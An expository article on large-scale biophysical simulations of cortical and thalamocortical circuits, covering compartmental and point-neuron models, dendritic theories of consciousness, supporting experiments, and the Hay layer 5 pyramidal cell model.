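# Large-scale biophysical simulations of cortical and thalamocortical circuits, and whether they would satisfy theories of consciousness

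## How cortical circuits are simulated

A biophysical simulation of the cerebral cortex is a computer program that calculates, in steps of a millisecond or less, how the voltages of model neurons change over time. Its equations represent the membranes, ion channels and synapses of real neurons. Since the 2000s, research groups have built such programs for pieces of mammalian cortex, with a few hundred to many millions of cells. Some models include dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives most of its input. Some include the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with almost the whole cortex, but few include both dendrites and the thalamus.

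Some neuroscientists think consciousness depends on specific parts of thalamocortical circuits. *Apical integration theory provides a neural basis for understanding disorganization and consciousness* (Silverstein, Zolnik and colleagues, 2026) summarises one such proposal, dendritic integration theory, which holds that normal conscious perception in mammals requires closed loops between thalamus and cortex, and that these loops close through the upper dendrites of large cortical output cells. Whether a simulation meets these requirements depends on its wiring and equations.

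### Layers and cells

Anatomists divide the cortical sheet into six layers, from layer 1 at the surface to layer 6 next to the white matter. A cortical neuron has a cell body (the soma), dendrites that collect input and an axon that carries output as spikes, which are voltage pulses lasting about a millisecond. At a synapse, where the axon meets another cell, each spike briefly opens channels in that cell's membrane. Spikes from excitatory neurons make the receiving cell more likely to spike, and those from inhibitory neurons make it less likely to.

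Most excitatory cells in the cortex are pyramidal neurons. They make up about 80% of cortical neurons, according to *Serotonin homeostasis and serotonin receptors as actors of cortical construction*, and send axons to other cortical areas and distant parts of the brain, whereas the great majority of inhibitory cells connect only locally. The ratio of excitatory to inhibitory cells is uncertain. *A method to estimate the cellular composition of the mouse brain* puts the inhibitory share of neurons in the mouse cortex at 25%, compared with around 20% in earlier work on rodents.

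The thick-tufted pyramidal neuron of layer 5, which carries the cortex's main output to the structures beneath it, is the most important cell for theories of consciousness. Ramaswamy and Markram (2015), in *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron*, describe its shape in rodents. Basal dendrites spread around a roughly triangular soma in the lower part of the layer. A single apical dendrite rises towards the surface, gives off oblique side branches and ends in a tuft in layer 1. Most excitatory synapses are on the basal and oblique branches and the lower apical dendrite. Inhibitory synapses cluster on the soma, the nearby dendrites, the start of the axon and the tuft.

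The tuft receives a different kind of input than the rest of the cell does. Silverstein and colleagues report that about 90% of the input to layer 1 comes over long-range connections, which carry information about goals, expectations and internal state. An axon running along the top of the cortex can reach many cells at once, because most pyramidal neurons send an apical dendrite there. *Cell-type specific innervation of cortical pyramidal cells at their apical dendrites* reports that 80–90% of pyramidal neurons are within reach near the border of layers 1 and 2.

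But the tuft is electrically distant from the soma. In rodents from about four weeks of age, a voltage change in the tuft shrinks by almost 85% before it reaches the soma, according to Ramaswamy and Markram. Tuft input strongly affects the cell's output mainly when it helps trigger a calcium spike in the apical dendrite. This happens most readily when the input nearly coincides with a spike at the soma. The cell then fires a burst, which is called back-propagation-activated calcium spike firing, or BAC firing.

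### The loop through the thalamus

*Sleep spindles in primates* (Yazdanbakhsh, Barbas and Zikopoulos, 2023) describes and models two overlapping circuits through which the thalamus and cortex excite each other. Core cells, common in the sensory parts of the thalamus, project narrowly to the middle cortical layers and get feedback from layer 6. Matrix cells, common in the parts that connect mainly with other cortical areas, project diffusely to the upper layers, and layer 5 pyramidal neurons drive them. A layer 5 cell can therefore excite a matrix cell whose axon returns to layer 1, where the layer 5 cell has its dendritic tuft.

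The thalamic reticular nucleus is a sheet of inhibitory neurons around the thalamus. It receives input from axons running in both directions between the thalamus and the cortex. It inhibits only the thalamus, but this can damp the whole exchange between the two.

Real thalamic cells fit the two types only loosely. *Morphological diversity of single neurons in molecularly defined cell types* traced the axons of single neurons in mice. Outside the sensory and motor relay nuclei, 79% of the cells had axon branches more than a millimetre long in layer 1, as expected of matrix cells, but their shapes varied considerably and many also had dense endings in layer 5. *Biophysical modeling of thalamocortical circuit dynamics* (Zikopoulos, Matuk and colleagues, 2026) notes that inhibitory interneurons inside the thalamus are sparse in rodents but make up as much as a third of thalamic neurons in primates.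 This difference makes it hard to model a human thalamus from rodent data.

### How a simulation advances

All the simulations repeat one short cycle. Kumbhar, Hines and colleagues (2019), in *CoreNEURON*, spell it out for NEURON, a widely used program for simulating neurons with branches. At every time step the computer does the following:

1. It delivers the spikes that are due to arrive now, and each one changes the state of its synapse.
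2. It adds up the currents that flow through ion channels and synapses at the present voltages.
3. It solves for the new voltages.
4. It updates the ion channels and synapses, many of which respond to voltage.
5. It checks which cells have crossed the threshold for a spike, and puts each new spike in a queue with a delay for every target.

Then the clock advances and the cycle repeats. The delays stand for the time a spike takes to travel down an axon and cross a synapse. They also make it practical to split a network over thousands of processors. No spike can affect another cell sooner than the shortest delay in the network, so the processors need to exchange spikes only once per interval of that length.

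Steps 2 and 3 hold most of the biology. A compartmental model cuts the neuron into short segments, each small enough to have a single voltage, and applies the same equation to every one:

$$C_k \frac{dV_k}{dt} = \sum_j g_{jk}\,(V_j - V_k) \;-\; I_{\text{ion},k} \;-\; I_{\text{syn},k}$$

$V_k$ is the voltage across the membrane of compartment $k$, and $t$ is time. $C_k$ is the capacitance, the charge the membrane stores per volt, so the left side is the capacitive current, the net flow of charge that changes the voltage. The sum is the axial current, which flows along the inside of the dendrite from each neighbouring compartment $j$. It depends on the voltage difference and the conductance $g_{jk}$ between the compartments, which is higher for thicker, shorter segments. $I_{\text{ion},k}$ and $I_{\text{syn},k}$ are the currents that leave through ion channels and synapses.

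Each type of channel adds a term to the ionic current. For the sodium channels behind an ordinary spike it is

$$I_{\text{Na}} = \bar g_{\text{Na}}\, m^3 h\,(V - E_{\text{Na}}), \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = \alpha_m(V)(1-m) - \beta_m(V)\,m$$

Here $V$ is the voltage of the compartment, $\bar g_{\text{Na}}$ the conductance with every channel open, and $E_{\text{Na}}$ the voltage at which the current would stop. The gates $m$ and $h$ run from 0 (shut) to 1 (open). The gate $m$ opens at rate $\alpha_m$ and closes at rate $\beta_m$, and $h$ has an equation of the same form. A rise in voltage opens $m$, sodium flows in, and the voltage rises further. Within about a millisecond, $h$ shuts the current off, and a potassium current with its own gate $n$ brings the voltage back down.

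Simulations model the current through a synapse as $g_s(V - E_s)$, where $E_s$ is high for an excitatory synapse and low for an inhibitory one. The conductance $g_s$ jumps when a spike arrives and then decays.

In these equations, a passive dendrite has only a leak, a channel whose conductance never changes, so its response is proportional to the current that enters it and fades with distance. *The Active Dendritic Tree* (2017), a chapter in a textbook of mathematics for neuroscientists, makes the passive cable active by adding voltage-dependent sodium and potassium currents. With enough voltage-dependent channels, a dendrite can produce its own spikes. In the apical dendrite of layer 5 cells, the most important of these are calcium channels. Dividing a model cell into more compartments doesn't give it this ability, because even a cell with 700 compartments can have entirely passive dendrites.

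### Neurons without branches

A point neuron has one voltage and no spatial extent, so the axial term disappears. Eugene Izhikevich's version is among the best known. Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, compares it with ten others. It has two variables:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 0.04v^2 + 5v + 140 - u + I, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = a(bv - u)$$

$$\text{if } v \ge 30 \text{ mV, then } v \leftarrow c \text{ and } u \leftarrow u + d$$

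Here $v$ is the membrane voltage in millivolts, $I$ is the total input current, and time is in milliseconds. The recovery variable $u$ represents the slower channel effects that pull the voltage back down. The constant $a$ sets how fast $u$ changes, and $b$ sets how strongly $u$ follows $v$. After a spike, $v$ resets to $c$ and $u$ increases by $d$, which makes the next spike harder to produce.

Izhikevich stresses that the 30 mV in the last line is the peak of the spike, not its threshold. The threshold follows from the equations. With $b = 0.2$ and no input, the cell rests at $v = -70$ mV and $u = -14$. If $u$ is held there, $dv/dt$ is zero at −70 and −55 mV. After a brief push to −60 mV, $v$ returns to rest, but after a push past −55 mV it climbs faster and faster until the reset rule applies. If earlier inhibition has lowered $u$, a smaller push triggers a spike, as in real neurons.

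With suitable values of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the model can reproduce all 20 firing patterns that Izhikevich lists for biological neurons, including bursts. Simulating one millisecond takes about 13 arithmetic operations, compared with 1,200 for one compartment with the sodium and potassium channels described above. Some models need fewer operations, but Izhikevich calls the simplest of them, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, "one of the worst models to use in simulations" because it cannot burst or adapt.

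### What the branches cost

Two hypothetical versions of a 10,000-cell network, both without synapses for now, show the difference in detail. In one, each cell is an Izhikevich neuron, updated every millisecond. In the other, each cell has 200 compartments, each with a voltage and the three gates $m$, $h$ and $n$, and the time step is 0.025 ms, a common choice for cells of this kind.

| | Point neurons | 200 compartments per cell |
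|---|---|---|
| State variables per cell | 2 | 800 |
| State variables in the network | 20,000 | 8 million |
| Steps per simulated second | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Updates per simulated second | 20 million | 320 billion |

The branches multiply the work by 16,000. Izhikevich's count of operations gives much the same answer, about 18,000.

Synapses widen the gap, since 3,000 per cell with one conductance each add 30 million variables, far more than the compartments do. In a point neuron, the program can often combine all synapses of one kind into a single decaying conductance. In a branched cell, it can combine only those in the same compartment, because a synapse's effect depends on its location on the dendritic tree.

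Two hundred compartments per cell is a moderate number. The networks that Kumbhar and colleagues used as benchmarks average between about 34 and 716. For one of them, a detailed model of rat somatosensory cortex, they count about 20,000 differential equations per neuron, including those for the connections. In *Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits*, Dura-Bernal, Neymotin and colleagues (2023) built a network about the size of the one in the table, with just over 10,000 neurons, more than 30 million synapses and over 700 compartments in each of its detailed layer 5 cells. Simulating one second took about 96 core-hours, or hours of work by a single processor core. Building the model and getting the results took more than 20,000 runs and 8 million core-hours, and most groups don't have that much computing time.

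### Copying a mechanism or its effects

So modelers have a strong incentive to leave the dendrites out, and for many purposes little seems lost. In Izhikevich's equations, changing $c$ and $d$ can turn a steadily firing cell into a bursting one. Whyte, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness*, do this for the soma of their layer 5 cells by changing $c$ from −65 to −55 mV and $d$ from 250 to 150, in a version of the equations with physical units. In a living cell, calcium channels in the apical dendrite cause the change to bursting, so they added a second, apical compartment to trigger it. They accept that equations for average firing rates alone would describe the perceptual switching in their simulations well, but such equations could not show what happens when an experimenter silences the apical dendrites.

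When a theory of consciousness names a biological mechanism, one has to ask whether a simulation contains that mechanism or only reproduces its effects. Anyone can answer this by reading the code to see, for example, whether it includes an apical compartment with channels that let it spike, and a matrix projection to layer 1.

It is much harder to say whether simulating the mechanism would suffice for consciousness. Inside the computer, $V_k$ is a number in memory, and no ions cross a membrane. This need not matter under computational functionalism, which holds that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness on any hardware. But on a causal-structure theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. Such a theory could rule out the simulation, however detailed, because the parts that affect one another are transistors.

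## What dendritic and thalamocortical theories require of a simulation

Most research on consciousness deals with activity across the whole brain, recorded with scanners or with sensors outside the skull. Researchers still lack a basic understanding of the underlying circuits, especially in humans, according to *Testing circuit-level theories of consciousness in humans* (2025). A few theories do address these circuits, and they imply fairly concrete requirements for what a simulation would have to contain or do.

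### Dendritic integration theory

Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum published dendritic integration theory in 2020, and Bachmann, Suzuki and Aru (2020) explained the role of the thalamus in it in *Dendritic Integration Theory*. Bachmann and colleagues distinguish the state of consciousness (awake, dreaming, in a coma) from its contents, such as a face or a pain. Since the 1990s, most researchers have looked for the contents in the cortex and treated the thalamus as a necessary background condition. Bachmann and colleagues think that state and contents interact inside individual layer 5 pyramidal neurons.

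Sensory information reaches the basal dendrites of these cells. Context reaches the apical tuft, partly from the thalamic matrix cells, which roughly correspond to the "non-specific thalamus" of the older literature. When the apical dendrite and the soma are coupled, context changes how the cell fires, and the matrix loop carries the result to much of the cortex. When they are uncoupled, the cell can still respond to sensory input, but context no longer affects its output and the signal does not complete the loop. On this theory, apical–somatic coupling helps determine both whether an animal is conscious and what it is conscious of.

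It follows that no area of the cortex is special. Cortical processing, however elaborate, is unconscious if its results don't reach the non-specific thalamus. *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* (Aru, Suzuki and colleagues, 2019) had already made a related prediction, that any cortical processing without layer 5 pyramidal neurons will be unconscious.

The theory would also explain why experience lags the first cortical response by at least 100 to 200 ms, since a signal needs time to travel round the loop. It might explain backward masking too, in which a second image, shown 50–70 ms after the first, can keep the first out of consciousness. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the first image starts the loop, but the second has arrived by the time the signal returns, and the signal benefits the second image instead. To reproduce these effects, a simulation needs realistic delays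 as well as the right wiring.

### Apical amplification

In *Apical amplification*, Marvan, Polák and colleagues (2021) build on the same cells but require less of them. In their view, apical input strengthens a response that sensory input has already started, for example by turning a single spike into a burst of two to four within about 20 ms, but it normally doesn't make a cell fire by itself. The brain computes shapes, colours and even word meanings unconsciously, and amplification helps some of them become conscious.

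According to the paper, context can do this without corrupting the sensory message because all input to the tuft adds up to a single voltage near the top of the apical trunk. That voltage can only strengthen or weaken the cell's response to its preferred feature, so it cannot carry separate information about goals, emotions or expectations.

Talis Bachmann is an author of both papers, and the two views overlap heavily. *Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity*, which compares them, notes that dendritic integration theory emphasizes states of consciousness more, while Marvan and colleagues concentrate on perception. Marvan and colleagues also try to do without strong loops, whereas Bachmann and colleagues require a loop through the thalamus. Marvan's group gives inhibitory cells a larger role. In their account, one class of interneurons keeps the apical dendrites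 under constant inhibition, and a second class inhibits the first, which frees a few selected cells to amplify. A simulation with one generic type of inhibitory neuron could not reproduce this mechanism.

### The dynamic core

Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman's dynamic core hypothesis, published in *Science* in 1998, starts from experience rather than cells. As the later review *Consciousness and complexity* recounts, they observed through introspection that each experience is unified and differs from a huge number of others the person could have had. They concluded that the neural process behind an experience must be integrated and differentiated at once.

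The proposed core is a cluster of neurons, spread over the thalamus and cortex, that for some hundreds of milliseconds interact much more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain. Reentry holds it together. Edelman and Gally (2013), in *Reentry*, define this as a continuing two-way exchange of signals along reciprocal axons between brain areas. To measure how differentiated the cluster is, Tononi and Edelman used a quantity called neural complexity:

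$$C_N(X) = \sum_{k=1}^{n/2} \left\langle MI\!\left(X_j^k;\; X - X_j^k\right) \right\rangle$$

$X$ is a system of $n$ units, such as cells or brain areas, and $X_j^k$ is one group of $k$ of them. $MI$ is mutual information, which measures how much the group's activity reveals about the activity of all the other units. The angle brackets denote the average over all groups of the same size. Complexity is zero if the units are independent. It is low if they all fire in unison, because every group shares the same information with the rest. It is high when different groups share different information with the rest. The number of groups grows exponentially with $n$, so for a network of 10,000 neurons one has to sample groups or find an approximation.

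Nothing in the formula refers to dendrites or cortical layers, and a network of point neurons could score well on it. (Tononi's later integrated information theory is much stricter about the physical hardware.)

### What the thalamus adds

Whyte, Redinbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Thalamic contributions to the state and contents of consciousness*, propose different roles for the thalamus's matrix and core cells. They agree with Bachmann and colleagues that matrix cells support wakefulness, and add that these cells set the threshold for perceiving something. But they think matrix axons spread too widely to support specific contents, such as the sight of a particular object. They propose that core cells maintain these contents through their narrower loop with the middle cortical layers and layer 6.

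The reticular nucleus provides the competition. Active thalamic cells excite reticular cells, which inhibit a wider group of thalamic cells, so the most active coalition of neurons tends to suppress the others. Arousal also works partly through the thalamus. Neuromodulators keep thalamic cells firing steadily during waking, whereas in deep sleep the cells fire rhythmic bursts that help pace the slow waves of the cortex.

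The case for core cells is weaker than the case for matrix cells. Some of it comes from working memory experiments in mice, in which silencing the mediodorsal nucleus of the thalamus impairs performance on tasks with a delay, apparently because frontal neurons can't sustain their activity. Whyte and colleagues concede that these experiments were not designed to separate conscious contents from what happens after perception.

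### What anaesthetics do to the apical dendrite

Suzuki and Larkum published the key experiment for dendritic integration theory in 2020. They used optogenetics, which makes neurons respond to light, to stimulate the apical dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal neurons in mice while recording from the cell bodies. In awake mice, the cells fired at high frequency, but under three different anaesthetics the effect of the same stimulation no longer reached the cell body.

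They then looked for the switch in awake mice. Silencing the posteromedial nucleus, a part of the thalamus involved in touch, uncoupled the cells just as anaesthesia had. So did a drug that blocks metabotropic glutamate receptors, which change a cell's excitability slowly through chemical reactions inside it. Blocking acetylcholine receptors also greatly weakened the effect at the soma, but blocking noradrenaline receptors did not. These results could explain why anaesthesia abolishes consciousness even though cortical neurons still fire and sensory signals still arrive.

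This is good evidence that coupling depends on the state of the brain and on the thalamus, but much weaker evidence that anaesthetised animals are unconscious because their cells uncouple. Anaesthetics have many other effects, and mice with a silenced posteromedial nucleus had uncoupled cells while awake. A defender of the theory can reply that these mice lost only the contents those cells would have carried, but recordings from cell bodies can't show what a mouse feels.

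Bachmann and colleagues also cite a 2009 imaging study by Murayama and Larkum. A puff of air on the hindlimb of a mouse or rat produced an apical response four times as strong in quiet waking as under anaesthesia, and 14 times as strong when the animal moved the limb. Bachmann and colleagues take this further increase as the mark of a conscious content, but moving the limb could by itself have changed the activity of the somatosensory cortex.

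Their main question is whether the thalamic switch acts on the whole cortex at once or can be on for one patch and off for the next. If it only acts globally, it could explain why anaesthetised animals are unconscious, but not why an awake animal perceives one thing and misses another.

### Whisker detection in mice

Naoya Takahashi and colleagues tested perception more directly in *Active cortical dendrites modulate perception* (2016). They trained mice to lick for water when they felt a whisker move, with many of the movements near the limit of what a mouse can detect. During the task, they imaged calcium in the apical dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal neurons in the somatosensory cortex. The calcium signal was stronger when the mice detected the movement than when they missed it.

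When the researchers activated the apical dendrites with light, the mice detected weaker movements and sometimes licked when no whisker had moved. When the researchers suppressed the dendrites with a drug, the mice detected only stronger movements. So apical activity is among the causes of detection in this task.

Takahashi, Ebner and colleagues (2020), in *Active dendritic currents gate descending cortical outputs in perception*, compared two classes of layer 5 cells. Activity linked to detection was largely confined to the thick-tufted cells that project below the cortex, as dendritic integration theory would predict. Bursts in these cells also distinguished hits from misses. They did not occur when the mice merely licked and got a reward, so preparing to move is an unlikely explanation. Silencing the posteromedial nucleus made the mice less sensitive, which is consistent with Suzuki and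 Larkum's finding that the same intervention uncouples the cells.

Still, a lick is weak evidence of conscious experience. Bachmann and colleagues interpret the false alarms as illusions, in which the mouse felt a touch that didn't happen. But they also accept that animals and people can respond appropriately to things they don't consciously perceive. Marvan and colleagues more cautiously say the experiment bears on consciousness only to the extent that such behaviour depends on consciousness.

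### Waking anaesthetised monkeys

Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues (2020) recorded 845 neurons in two macaques for *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex*. The neurons were in the frontal and parietal cortex and in the central lateral nucleus, a part of the thalamus with many matrix cells. Neurons in this nucleus and in the deep cortical layers fired less during sleep and under two anaesthetics than during waking. Neurons in the upper and middle layers showed no such change.

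Next, the researchers kept the monkeys under stable anaesthesia for at least two hours and stimulated the thalamus electrically, in 261 blocks. They scored arousal on a scale based on clinical ones. Some monkeys opened their eyes, blinked, reached out and pulled back from a toe pinch while the anaesthetic was still flowing. These effects generally faded fast when the stimulation ended. At 50 Hz, close to the waking firing rate of some central lateral neurons, 55 stimulations reached an arousal score of at least 3, with a mean of 4.7, while another 171 scored lower, with a mean below 1. Stimulation worked best near the centre of the nucleus, and 2, 10 and 200 Hz were less effective than 50 Hz. Effective stimulation also raised firing in the deep layers of the parietal cortex and restored some of the waking communication between cortical areas.

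The monkeys looked awake, but they could not report any experience. An animal can also be awake without being conscious. In *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness*, Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues (2022) stimulated the same nucleus in awake macaques. Stimulation at 10 and 200 Hz made the animals stare vacantly, much as people do in an absence seizure, without obviously reducing their arousal. This suggests that the nucleus does more than keep an animal awake, although the researchers again had to infer the loss of consciousness from behaviour.

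Older lesion studies pose a problem for thalamic theories. *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* describes cats that had lost the whole thalamus except the part that relays vision. They were awake and moving within one to three days, though a normal waking EEG took ten days to return. In human patients, damage confined to the thalamus did not abolish wakefulness. Bachmann and colleagues could answer that the cats were awake without being conscious. But that answer would weaken the evidence from monkeys that open their eyes under stimulation, because they might also be awake without being conscious.

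### Cause or accompaniment

The experiments make it hard to dismiss coupling and the matrix thalamus as side effects of waking, because behaviour changed when researchers changed them. But anything that changes the output of layer 5 pyramidal neurons also changes everything that depends on that output. The basis of consciousness might therefore be a later process, such as the broadcasting of information across the cortex that global workspace theory proposes. Supporters of both dendritic theories offer them as a cellular mechanism for such broader theories.

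If coupling inside the cell is part of what consciousness is, a simulation built from point neurons lacks something essential. If coupling is only the way mammals happen to amplify and spread signals, a simpler network that did the same job might do just as well. These experiments can't decide between the two possibilities, because every animal in them had real dendrites.

Under these theories, the requirements below are necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. The first, third and fourth can mostly be checked by inspecting a model's code and wiring, while the others can be checked only by running it.

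1. Layer 5 pyramidal neurons have active apical dendrites and are capable of BAC firing. Dendritic integration theory and apical amplification both require this. Whyte and colleagues' account relies on the same bursts. The dynamic core hypothesis does not need them.

2. Apical–somatic coupling can switch on and off. The same input to the tuft should drive the soma in a waking state and fail to do so under simulated anaesthesia. This is central to dendritic integration theory, in which the matrix thalamus and acetylcholine control the switch, and Whyte and colleagues adopt it. Apical amplification needs at least a variable strength of coupling, under the control of neuromodulators and inhibitory cells.

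3. Core and matrix cells form closed loops with the cortex, with realistic delays. Dendritic integration theory requires the matrix loop. Whyte and colleagues require both loops and the reticular nucleus. The dynamic core hypothesis requires two-way traffic between thalamus and cortex, but not these cell types. For apical amplification, the thalamus is one source of apical input among several.

4. Long-range feedback from other cortical areas reaches layer 1. Both dendritic theories require it, because it carries the context. A model of one small piece of cortex can only imitate it with artificial input. The dynamic core hypothesis requires long-range connections in both directions, whatever layer they end in.

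5. Neuromodulators or an equivalent control move the whole circuit between waking and sleep-like states. Dendritic integration theory, apical amplification and Whyte and colleagues' account all depend on this. The dynamic core hypothesis leaves the means open.

6. Activity lasts for hundreds of milliseconds after a brief stimulus and is both integrated and differentiated, so neither random firing nor a seizure would qualify. This is the main requirement of the dynamic core hypothesis, and Whyte and colleagues share it. Dendritic integration theory requires activity to keep circulating through the thalamus, but sets no level of complexity. Apical amplification could make do with a few short cycles of amplification.

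## Simulating a pyramidal neuron whose dendrites fire

Both dendritic theories require a model layer 5 cell that can produce BAC firing, which physiologists described in rats in 1999. No model reproduced both BAC firing and the cell's ordinary firing until 2011.

### From one spike to a burst

Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann (1999), in *A new cellular mechanism for coupling inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, kept slices of rat somatosensory cortex alive in a bath and attached up to three glass pipettes to the same layer 5 cell, at the soma and along the apical dendrite. Through the pipettes they injected current and recorded voltage. In one cell, they injected 0.3 nanoamperes (nA) into the dendrite, 770 µm from the soma, with the time course of a synaptic input. The voltage at the soma rose by only 1.4 mV, and nothing spiked. But when they injected current at the soma and then the same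 0.3 nA into the dendrite 5 ms later, the cell fired a burst:

1. The current at the soma set off an ordinary sodium spike, which started in the axon.
2. The spike also travelled back up the apical dendrite, becoming lower and broader on the way. This is back-propagation. A single back-propagating spike could not trigger a calcium spike by itself.
3. It reached the upper dendrite while the injected current was raising the voltage there, and together they crossed the threshold for a calcium spike.
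4. The calcium spike lasted tens of milliseconds, long enough to push the soma past its own threshold again, and more sodium spikes followed.

Without the somatic spike, a calcium spike in this cell took 1.2 nA, four times as much. Across all 27 cells, the somatic spike cut the current needed in the dendrite to 49% on average, and the bursts had two or three spikes about 10 ms apart. Only six of the 27 cells also burst in response to plain current at the soma. So a point neuron set to burst reproduces a different property, bursting in response to plain current, which most of these cells lacked.

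The dendritic current worked best 3–7 ms after the somatic spike. Between 10 and 130 ms after it, a calcium spike was slightly harder to trigger than with no somatic spike. Ledergerber and Larkum (2012), in *The Time Window for Generation of Dendritic Spikes*, repeated the measurement in nine layer 5 cells and found a similar drop in threshold, of 41%. Pyramidal cells in layers 2/3 and 6 also showed the effect, but in a narrower time window, and their dendritic spikes did not make them burst. This fits the theories' emphasis on layer 5, although layer 2/3 cells do burst in awake animals, so slice recordings may exaggerate the difference.

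When Larkum and colleagues made a single inhibitory neuron fire once, the calcium spike and the burst disappeared in all five cells they tested, but the first somatic spike remained. Stimulating many inhibitory axons at once prevented BAC firing for up to 400 ms. They suspected that without some control of this kind, cells in a connected cortex would burst continuously. A network of BAC-firing cells therefore needs inhibitory synapses on the apical dendrites as well as on the somas.

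In a living brain, many small synapses supply the current instead of a pipette. Suzuki and Aru (2025), in *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?*, describe how synapses on the same thin branch of the tuft can together trigger a local spike through NMDA receptors. These receptors are channels that open only when glutamate arrives and the voltage is already raised. One NMDA spike can't reliably make the cell fire, but several on different branches can add up to a calcium spike near the main fork of the apical dendrite.

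### The Hay model

Hay, Hill and colleagues (2011), in *Models of Neocortical Layer 5b Pyramidal Cells*, started from a microscope reconstruction of one thick-tufted cell from a 36-day-old rat. They cut it into about 200 compartments, none longer than 20 µm, and gave each region its own channels:

- The soma has two sodium currents, two calcium currents and several potassium currents, one of which responds to calcium inside the cell. It also stands in for the start of the axon, where real spikes begin.
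- The apical dendrite has sodium, calcium and potassium channels, at densities that differ from those at the soma. It also has a current called I<sub>h</sub>, which grows with distance from the soma and dampens inputs.
- The basal dendrites have only a leak and I<sub>h</sub>, so they cannot spike.

The calcium channels are concentrated in a "hot zone" 685–885 µm from the soma, just past the main fork. Channels that open at low voltages are 100 times as dense there as elsewhere on the apical tree, and channels that open at high voltages are 10 times as dense. Hay and colleagues chose the zone's boundaries themselves, because experiments had shown only that calcium spikes start most easily somewhere between 600 and 1,000 µm.

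Nobody can count every type of channel on every patch of a neuron, so an evolutionary algorithm searched for channel densities that would make a simulated cell match real recordings. The search had 22 free parameters. The algorithm simulated 1,000 candidate cells, kept and varied those that best matched the recordings, and repeated this for 500 generations. A run took two to five days on hundreds of processor cores.

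To score a candidate, the program compared it with real cells on up to 20 features. Ten describe BAC firing, such as the width of the calcium spike, the number of somatic spikes and the height of the back-propagating spike at 620 and 800 µm. The other ten describe how the cell fires when it receives steady current at the soma for two seconds. The error in feature $i$ is

$$e_i = \frac{|f_i - \mu_i|}{\sigma_i}$$

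where $f_i$ is the candidate's value, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation in the recordings. For example, real calcium spikes lasted 37.4 ms with a standard deviation of 1.3 ms, so a candidate with a 40 ms spike has an error of 2. Hay and colleagues accepted a model if every error was below a limit of two to three.

One of the models they fitted to BAC firing gave these results, with the dendritic current injected 620 µm from the soma:

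| Current at the soma | Current in the apical dendrite | Calcium spike? | Spikes at the soma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 nA for 5 ms | None | No | 1 |
| None | 0.5 nA | No | 0 |
| 1.9 nA for 5 ms | 0.5 nA, within 5 ms | Yes | 3 |
| None | 2.5 nA | Yes | 2 |

The weak dendritic current raised the local voltage by 14 mV and the somatic voltage by only 2.5 mV, but it increased the output from one spike to three. In a passive cell, it would have made little difference to the output. Dendritic current could also make the cell fire without any somatic current, but it had to be five times as strong.

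### How a fitted cell can go wrong

The model in the table failed the other test, because with steady current at the soma it fired too slowly and its spikes had the wrong shape. Hay and colleagues then fitted a second set of models to the somatic recordings alone. The example they give from this set fired correctly at the soma, but back-propagating spikes faded almost as they would in a passive dendrite, and even intense current in the dendrite did not trigger a calcium spike. The model had too few sodium channels in the apical dendrite, and its density of one potassium channel was nearly 40 times the highest compatible with BAC firing.

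The somatic recordings barely constrained the dendrites. When Hay and colleagues removed every apical channel except I<sub>h</sub> and the leak, they could still fit the somatic firing with much the same channel densities at the soma. So a good match to somatic recordings is no evidence that a model's apical dendrite works. This matters for network builders because somatic recordings are much easier to get, and the Allen Institute fitted a large library of cell models to them.

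Fitting all 20 features at once didn't work either, even with 5,000 candidates and 2,000 generations. Hay and colleagues succeeded in two stages. They took the BAC-firing model that did best on the somatic test, kept its dendritic parameters fixed and searched again for the somatic densities, which gave four acceptable models. Even in the best of these, spikes in a burst were 15 ms apart, compared with an average of 9.9 ms in real cells, but they accepted this because such a value occurred in the recordings.

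They then tested the model on a behavior they had not used to fit it. In real cells, a fast enough train of somatic spikes can trigger a calcium spike without any dendritic input. The critical rate varies from 50 to 200 spikes per second and averages around 100. In the model, five spikes at 70 per second produced no calcium spike, five at 120 per second did, and the critical rate was near 100. This match is better evidence for the model than the fit itself, because the search could not have tuned the model to produce it.

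Even when a model fits well, one problem is that many other models do too. The search that targeted only BAC firing found 899 acceptable models. The density of apical sodium channels had to stay within a narrow range, but several other channels could be absent if the rest compensated. A successful model therefore doesn't reveal which channels the real cell uses. Two models that behave identically in these tests could respond differently to an anaesthetic or a neuromodulator, and dendritic integration theory is about such changes.

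Another is that the densities were fitted to one cell's shape. When Hay and colleagues put them in a second, similar cell, a somatic spike alone triggered BAC firing, with no apical input. In a network, such a cell would burst whenever it spiked and would not detect coincidences. In a third cell, whose apical dendrite forked only 200 µm from the soma, even a new search found no good model of BAC firing. *Apical length governs computational diversity of layer 5 pyramidal neurons* reports that BAC firing disappeared when the Hay model's parameters were applied to a mouse cell with an apical trunk half as long, even with the hot zone moved and shortened to match. A network builder who copies one set of densities onto thousands of different shapes has to check each cell.

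The term "active dendrites" can also mislead, because a model can have them without producing BAC firing. Before 2011, modellers had simulated layer 5 cells whose spikes back-propagated realistically, but many of these models had no calcium channels in the apical dendrite and could not produce BAC firing. One pre-2011 model could, but it did not fire properly in response to steady somatic current.

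### Adding synapses

Shai, Anastassiou and colleagues (2015), in *Physiology of Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex*, recorded from layer 5 cells in mice and adjusted the Hay model by hand to match, mainly by increasing the low-voltage calcium channels in the dendrites by a factor of 1.6. Instead of injecting current, they then scattered synapses with NMDA receptors over the model's basal dendrites and tuft, and activated each synapse at a random moment within 100 ms.

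Activating 175 basal synapses made the cell fire once, and activating 100 tuft synapses didn't make it fire. Activating both groups together produced a calcium spike and a burst of four action potentials. Both groups are small for a cell that, according to *Burst control*, receives about 10,000 synapses in rodents, only about 20% of them from the local circuit.

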